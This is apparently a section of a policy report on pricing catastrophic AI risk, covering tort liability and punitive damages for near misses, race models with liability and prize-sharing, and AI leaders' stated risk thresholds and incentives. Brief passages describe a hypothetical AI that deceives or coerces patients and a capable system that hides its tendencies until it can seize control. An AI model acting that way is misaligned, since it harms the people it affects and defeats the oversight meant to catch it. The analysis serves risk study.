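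One way around this is to charge for the risk in advance, as a carbon tax charges for emissions. Weil supports carbon taxes but told Filan that AI is different. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but two AI systems of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so a tax on size would charge a careful company as much as a careless one. To tax the risk instead, the government would have to measure how dangerous each system is before its release, and he doesn't think anyone can do that yet.

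*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes collecting the money after near misses instead. Courts would hold developers liable for certain harms even if they had taken reasonable care. If an AI system caused a harm small enough to compensate, but in a way that suggested a much worse one was possible, the developer would also pay punitive damages for the larger risk.

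His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces patients into taking part. Some suffer serious side effects and sue. The system did things its makers never intended, and a more capable one might have hidden this tendency until it could do far more damage. If releasing the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe a millionth of the monetary value assigned to the harm of extinction, spread over the cases connected with that risk.

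Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

punitive damages = H × (c / C) × (e / E).

Here H is the expected harm for which no one could collect damages in court, c is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and C is the total ordinary damages the system is expected to cause. The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected with the catastrophe. The value of e is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of this injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would lower the risk of catastrophe by only 10%. E is the average of e over all the injuries.

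The formula does not specify the value of extinction, but with the figures used here, H is $116 billion for a one-in-a-million risk. If 100 patients had equal injuries, each would receive $1.16 billion on top of their ordinary damages. The formula's last fraction gives developers a reason to fix the underlying problem, because precautions that prevent only the small injuries would barely reduce what they owe.

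But the developer has to be able to pay. Weil told Filan that insurance policies currently cover at most about $10 billion, although his paper assumed a limit of $1 trillion. He accepts that the approach therefore requires near misses to be much more common than catastrophes. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm up to 1,000 times the insurable limit.

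The $116 quadrillion cost of human extinction is about 116,000 times even the $1 trillion limit. The damages would be large enough for a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction if it also had a 12% chance of causing a near miss. If the chance of extinction were 1%, the developer would have to expect more than 1,000 near misses, each costing $1 trillion. The proposal could therefore work for systems that are very unlikely to kill everyone, but not for the most dangerous ones.

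Near misses might also be rare because, as in Weil's example, a capable system could behave well until it was able to take control. And developers might learn to prevent embarrassing small failures without making a catastrophe much less likely, a danger Weil acknowledges in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

The law would also have to change, because US courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, partly because a legislature can announce the rule before the first accident, while a court has to wait for a case.

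He would also require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with their systems' dangerous capabilities. This helps when developers underestimate the risk, because they would have to convince a more cautious insurer before launching. But an insurer doesn't pay claims after extinction either, so a selfish insurer has no reason to charge for that risk. The premium would reflect extinction risk only as far as the insurer expected to pay punitive damages for near misses.

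Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which AI companies would jointly cover damages too large for any one of them to pay. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, perhaps estimated from its computing power and AI revenue. This would raise the limit on what victims can collect and give companies a reason to watch each other. But a few large companies together can't pay thousands of times more than one can, so the harm from extinction would still far exceed the limit. If the formula used only computing power and revenue, a company couldn't lower its share by making its systems safer.

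### Liability and prize-sharing in a race

Tan's model of the race between two players includes a payment in advance. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a regulator makes the leader liable for an extra amount if the launch goes wrong. Unlike the cost of the catastrophe itself, this liability falls only on the leader, so it doesn't cancel out when a player compares leading with following. With a liability of K, leading is better than following only if the prize is at least

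(I + (1 − π)K) / π.

The planner's threshold is (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π, so the developer's threshold matches it when the liability K equals 2D. In the earlier example, with an investment of 10, a catastrophe cost of 90 and a 90% chance of success, a liability of 180 raises the prize the developer needs to launch from 11 to 31, the same as the planner's.

In the race, the leader has to pay for two deaths, although only one other player would die. Each player ignores even their own death, since they expect the rival to expose them to the same danger, so the liability has to cover the leader's own death as well as the rival's. The corrective charge above covers only other people's lives because the developer in that case already counts their own.

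The leader would have to deposit the money in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before launching. It would lose the deposit if it launched without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. Tan acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller deposit would still raise the launch threshold, and the full amount might be feasible for disasters that people survive.

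The deposit could also be much smaller if the leader was certain to lose it. A 10% chance of paying 180 has the same expected cost as a certain payment of 18. For real extinction risks, the certain charge is $116 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, which a very large company might conceivably raise. For a 1% chance, it is over $1 quadrillion, or about ten years of world output. A charge that large would amount to a ban unless the public's expected gains were comparably large and the developer was paid for them.

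Sharing the prize reduces the reward for being first. If the follower receives a share S of the prize, Tan finds that the players launch no earlier than the planner would when S is at least

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

In the example, this share is 9/28, or 32%. It would be 47% if the catastrophe were ten times as bad, and it stays below half however bad the catastrophe is. A "windfall clause", an agreement to redistribute very large AI profits, could provide such a share.

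Prize-sharing has an advantage over liability in this model. With a liability of 180 and a prize of 31, the leader and the follower each expect to lose 9, so both would still prefer that nobody launched. If they share the prize instead, with 32% going to the follower, both break even at that point. A player who fears total defeat might also accept losing a deposit in order to win, so Tan recommends using both measures.

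Sharing the prize between the two players would remove most of their incentive to race, but it wouldn't make either of them take into account the risk to the other 8.2 billion people. A liability could include those people's lives, but that would make the deposit even less affordable.

### Measuring the added risk

All of these schemes need an estimate of how much a system adds to the risk of extinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* acknowledges that both the cost of ruin and the probability of success are unobservable in practice. At $116 billion for each one-in-a-million chance of extinction, even small disagreements about the risk are expensive. If one evaluator estimated it at 1 in 10 million and another at 1 in 100,000, the resulting charges would be about $12 billion and $1.2 trillion. Real estimates of AI risk differ by much more than this hundredfold gap.

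Tan suggests erring on the side of a larger shared prize, because the losses from a late launch are finite and recoverable. That is only partly right, since some people would die while waiting for better medicine, and those losses are permanent.

Weil replies that regulators who write safety rules need to know even more, because they must know both how large the risk is and what to do about it. Liability leaves the second problem to developers. He adds that juries can be inaccurate as long as they don't consistently err in one direction, since developers respond to the damages they expect on average. An accident would also give the court some evidence about the system, and safety researchers could test how the system might have caused a catastrophe. Those tests would give a minimum estimate of the risk, because they would miss any route to catastrophe that nobody had thought of.

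Hanson proposed replacing case-by-case estimates with a fixed formula. Damages would increase with the number of items an accident matches on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil told Filan that the formula seems fairly arbitrary and that many items on the list aren't simple yes-or-no questions. A fixed formula would be more predictable, but developers would try to avoid the listed items whether or not that made their systems safer.

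The Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh defends using cost-benefit analysis anyway. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), he accepts that nobody can calculate the probability of extinction the way an insurer calculates that of a car accident. But he argues that without the analysis, we would have no disciplined way to consider how much humanity could lose.

The difficulty of measuring risk is a strong objection to calling any particular charge optimal, but a weaker one to having a charge at all, because a selfish developer who bears the whole cost of safety currently values a one-in-a-million reduction in risk at only $14.20. A charge of $1 billion per one-in-a-million, less than 1% of the full amount, would make that reduction worth about 70 million times as much to the developer. However, the charge would encourage real safety work only if the estimated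 risk fell when the true risk did, so evaluators need to tell safer systems from more dangerous ones more than they need to get the level of risk right.

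## What developers and the public say they would accept

The thresholds so far are for hypothetical developers, and very few people in the field have said what extinction risk they would accept. The best-known number is the 2% "Faust parameter" that Scott Aaronson gave while working on AI safety at OpenAI.

### Stated thresholds

In February 2023 Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?*, defined the term as the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02". The only benefit in Aaronson's definition is knowledge, not longer or richer lives, so it is narrower than Häggström's use of the term suggests.

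He said he wanted language models to exist largely out of curiosity and wonder. An AI clever enough to be terrifying, he said, would presumably also be clever enough to prove things that people can't, such as the Riemann hypothesis. He also worried about being too cautious. Campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world, but in his view they forced it to burn more fossil fuels and so helped cause the climate crisis.

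On Jones's scale, where an average American's life has a utility of 6, someone who would accept at most a 2% risk of extinction values success at about 0.12 units. A selfish person would get the same benefit from consuming about 13% more. That isn't a high value to put on the answers to humanity's greatest questions, so a 2% limit seems modest for someone who counts only people now alive.

The extinction risk Aaronson said he would accept is far too high for someone who counts 100 future populations as well as the present one and expects them to learn the answers later anyway. Only present people would then gain from taking the risk, so the threshold could never exceed 1 in 101, however much they valued the answers. Aaronson was presumably giving future people less weight than this, or thought that humanity might otherwise never learn the answers.

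AI has since provided some of the answers. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis. Someone as curious as Aaronson therefore has slightly less to gain from the next risky system than in 2023.

One commenter on the post called Aaronson's position inconsistent, arguing that nobody could reasonably put the risk from AI below about 30%. This would be a good objection if that estimate were right, since a 2% threshold supports going ahead only when the risk is below 2%. Other readers mistook the threshold for Aaronson's estimate of the risk. He corrected them the next month in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* and gave an actual estimate, which also happened to be about 2%, of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. He thought the race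 was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity, and on balance he favoured going ahead with "extreme caution".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has in effect stated a threshold of zero. He told Fortune's editor that no gamble with humanity is acceptable (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). But in a Vanity Fair interview the next month, he said the probability that AI ends human civilisation is not zero (赵, *Altman深度访谈*). If he meant both statements literally, OpenAI should already have stopped. He may have meant that he would not knowingly release a system with a serious chance of killing everyone, but that doesn't specify how large a chance is serious.

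In the same interview, Altman compared AI with aviation, where planes still crash despite very strict regulation. He said the political process should decide how much risk is acceptable, not technology companies alone. This matches Häggström's view of who should choose, but we can't infer from it how much risk Altman himself would accept.

### Stated probabilities

Leaders of AI companies more often say how likely a catastrophe is than how much risk they would accept. Shontell reports estimates of 10% to 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but doesn't give dates or the original wording. The wording matters because Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, describes Amodei's range as the apparent probability of "something bad happening", which could include disasters that most people survive.

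An Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Altman said in July that AI probably won't kill everyone but wouldn't give a figure, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, don't fully agree about the risks, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

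Amodei gives a figure of 25% and keeps working, but this doesn't show that he would accept a 25% risk of extinction. Continuing to work shows only that a person would accept at least as much risk as they think their own work adds. The total risk from AI can be much higher than the added risk, which can even be negative. For example, a founder might believe that the total risk is 25% but would rise to 27% if their company closed, because less careful rivals would take its place. That founder would continue even if they were unwilling to add any risk at all.

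The founder may also expect the risk to fall before anyone launches a system that could kill everyone. If safety work halves the risk each year, it falls from 25% to 2% in less than four years. If the risk falls by only 10% a year, that takes 24 years. Someone who expects fast progress could work on AI today, put the current risk at 25% and still refuse to launch until it fell to 2%. This explanation is much less plausible if progress is slow, since few people in the industry seem to be planning for a launch in 2050.

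Accepting a 25% risk would not show that a founder was selfish. In the now-or-never model with a 3% discount rate, a selfish person with 40 years left accepts a 44% risk in return for a very long life. An altruist who counts everyone now alive, and expects them all to get the same benefit, accepts the same risk, so both would accept 25%. A founder who gave full weight to future generations, and thought that waiting would make AI much safer, would refuse.

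Finally, people may not mean their numbers very literally. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson joked that he got his 2% by taking the geometric mean of what his most worried friends would consider sane (about 50%) and what all his other friends would (about 0.1%), so that both groups would sneer at him equally. That mean is about 2.2%. His more serious purpose was to make people less confident that they know what counts as AI doom.

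Ranges as wide as 10% to 25% also don't settle whether a developer should go ahead. The developer on average US consumption who has a γ of 2 and expects a 100-fold gain has a threshold of 14.2%, so they should go ahead at 10% and stop at 25%.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, and says he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. His hopeful tone is consistent with a 25% risk, the upper end of his range, because that leaves a 75% chance that things go well.

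### Statements and acts of restraint

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. They called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

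This commitment is less restrictive than it sounds, because it compares never building superintelligence with certainly losing control of it. If losing control meant death, every self-interested developer in this report would make the same choice, including those who would accept a 43% risk for a large enough fortune. To turn the commitment into a threshold, Altman and Brockman would have to say what probability of losing control is too high. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to companies that didn't. The same statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

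The commitment does go somewhat beyond self-preservation, because it also covers outcomes in which people lose control of the future but survive. A selfish founder who expected to live comfortably under an AI's rule would have no reason to object to such an outcome.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than statements. OpenAI says that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". 赵 reports that the company also held back a model, Astra 6.1, because it failed OpenAI's safety standards. On the day of OpenAI's statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. According to Landymore, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

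Anthropic's six-week delay is compatible with selfishness as well as with altruism. A healthy person in their thirties has about a 0.2% chance of dying in a year, or 0.023% in six weeks. If nearly all the value of their life would come after a successful launch, and we ignore the lost revenue, a selfish person should accept a six-week delay that lowers the extinction risk by more than about 1 in 4,300. Someone who believes the total risk is 10% or more could easily expect six weeks of extra safety work to achieve that. A delay of several years would tell us more about a founder's concern for other people, because a selfish founder would lose far more by it.

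Some of the developers' caution also depends on what their rivals do. Ronacher notes that Altman and Musk both supported Amodei's call in September to pace frontier model development. That month, Amodei said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, "We need to slow down." In the race models, selfish developers who prefer a joint pause but won't stop alone would make similar statements.

### What surveys ask the public

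Public surveys about extinction from AI mostly measure how likely people think it is, how worried they are, and what they think the government should do. Few seem to measure the highest risk respondents would accept, so we can't compare the models' social thresholds with one measured in the public.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults online in April 2023. It asked whether they supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research, how likely they thought extinction was within 10 and 50 years, and whether AI should be regulated in a similar way to how the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. The regulation question is the closest to a question about whether developers should have to prove safety first, because drug companies need the agency's approval before selling a new drug. But a person could support an AI regulator without wanting it to demand proof,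 and approved drugs still carry some risk.

In June 2023 the organisation asked US adults about a Center for AI Safety statement that many prominent people in the industry had signed. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war (Jamie E and Moss 2023, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*). A follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, reports that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed.

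Agreement with the statement is weak evidence of how much risk someone would accept. A person who would accept none could agree, and so could a person who would accept 10% but thinks the present risk is 20%. Disagreement doesn't show tolerance for risk either. Of those who disagreed and explained why, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, 8.8% said AI would remain under human control, and others thought different problems were more urgent. These people mostly doubt that the danger is real or pressing, which is different from accepting it in exchange for some benefit.

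Small changes in a survey can also affect the answers. The polling company YouGov revised its questions about AI ending humanity so that respondents did not have to assume this was possible. The new version listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction, and asked people how concerned they were only if they had not called extinction by AI "impossible". YouGov also wanted to avoid asking about a pause first, which could make people more negative.

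A survey that did ask for an acceptable risk would have to say what happens if people refuse it. In the earlier models, a person with 60 years left who discounted the future at 3% a year would accept a 34% risk for a very long life if the choice were now or never. A healthy person in their thirties who could wait for safety work would accept only about 2%. If the survey didn't specify the alternative, respondents with identical preferences could give answers more than ten times apart. It would also have to say who would benefit. Even then, Häggström may be right that many people would think the question was crazy.

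### What the founders stand to gain

One input to the models is how much a developer would gain from success, and Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public is an unusually good source for this. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares. The company has put another 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the total, into a public benefit fund, which implies that there are about 17 billion shares and that each founder owns roughly 1.4%. An earlier report, *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026), put Amodei's holding at about 2%, but the filing is better evidence.

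If success added $100 billion to the company's value, each founder's shares would be worth an extra $1.4 billion. If Anthropic also captured only 2.2% of the value it created, as Nordhaus estimated for past innovations, each founder would get about 0.03% of the total gain. By the small-risk formula, a founder with an average American VSL would then accept about 2.6 million times the level of risk that is best for people now alive. A founder with a VSL 100 times higher would accept about 26,000 times that level.

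Each Anthropic founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. If they keep the pledge, each founder's extra $1.4 billion falls to about $280 million. For small gains, the private threshold is proportional to the gain, so the pledge would cut it to a fifth. But $280 million is about 20 times the US value of a statistical life, which is too large for that approximation, so we need to calculate the threshold from the utility function.

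The next table shows the private threshold for the same rich developer, who consumes 100 times the US average and whose consumption would grow another 100-fold with success. It covers two cases: the developer gives away 80% of the gain only, or 80% of both the gain and what they already have.

| Curvature (γ) | No pledge | Gives away 80% of the gain | Gives away 80% of existing wealth and of the gain |
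|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 22% | 34% |
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.71% |

Giving away most of the gain makes the developer more cautious if γ is 1, but makes almost no difference if γ is 2, because then the last 80% of such a large fortune would add almost nothing to the developer's well-being.

The pledge raises the threshold if it also covers the developer's existing wealth. The developer would then go from 20 times the average consumption to 2,000 times, which is still a 100-fold increase, but they start out poorer and have less to lose. The Anthropic pledge covers shares the founders already own, so the last column may describe the founders better if most of their wealth is in Anthropic. These calculations assume that a founder gets no satisfaction from giving.

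The pledge is also evidence about what the founders want. If γ is 2, giving away 80% of their present wealth lowers the rich developer's utility by 0.04 units, or less than 1%, and a selfish person might do it for a little public admiration. If γ is 1, it lowers their utility by 1.6 units, or 15%. So a founder who keeps such a pledge probably cares about other people or gets little from extra money, and is unlikely to be the selfish person with log utility who would risk extinction for another 100-fold gain in consumption. However, the founders have yet to give away most of what they pledged, and they might not follow through.

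The founders can keep power while giving away their money. A company they own jointly holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profits. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep a say in how that share votes. Their control is incomplete, because a separate trust elects most of the board. But to the extent that founders want power or fame, the pledge does not lower their private threshold for extinction risk.

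Altman is a more extreme case. 赵 reports that Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI and now wishes he had taken some. If he cared only about consumption and had no indirect stake, OpenAI's success would benefit him about as much as it would anyone else with his wealth. With a γ of 2, his threshold would then be very low, since doubling the consumption of someone already at 100 times the average justifies a risk of only 0.07%. Presumably he stays in the job for some other reason, such as power, fame, curiosity, the hope of a longer life or concern for other people.

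### Whether anyone resembles the self-interested developer

The evidence against pure self-interest is strongest when someone gives up something valuable and gets little personal safety in return. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought no leading AI company was acting responsibly. Winnerman (2026) says in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* that Coxon gave up his stock options shortly before the company was expected to go public.

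Leaving didn't protect Coxon from an AI catastrophe, which would kill former employees too. Suppose, for illustration, that his stock options were worth $1 million and that he had the average US value of a statistical life. A selfish person in his position should resign only if resigning lowered the total extinction risk by about 7 percentage points, more than any single researcher could plausibly expect. He may have valued the attention his resignation received, but concern for others or a wish not to take part seems a better explanation.

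If people with low thresholds or high estimates of the risk resign, an AI company's staff will increasingly be people who accept more risk or believe there is less of it. Their willingness to keep working there therefore doesn't show what a typical engineer would accept. One person's resignation also may not lower the risk much if someone with a higher threshold takes over the job.

Founders' spending on safety would be better evidence of the risk they accept than anything they say. A $100 million safety programme costs a founder who owns 1.4% of the company about $1.4 million. At a VSL of $1.42 billion, a selfish founder should approve it only if it lowers the extinction risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Founders who regularly approved such programmes for much smaller reductions would be counting lives other than their own, provided the programmes brought no commercial benefit. But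 safety work also protects a company's reputation, and outsiders rarely know how much risk the founders expected it to remove.

On present evidence, "purely selfish" is a poor description of Coxon and probably of any founder who carries out the pledge. But people can give away most of their money and still put far too little weight on 8.2 billion strangers. Someone who valued each stranger's life at a millionth of their own would treat everyone else's deaths as equivalent to 8,200 deaths like theirs. They would be far more altruistic than the developer in the models, but would still spend about a million times too little on safety work they paid for themselves.
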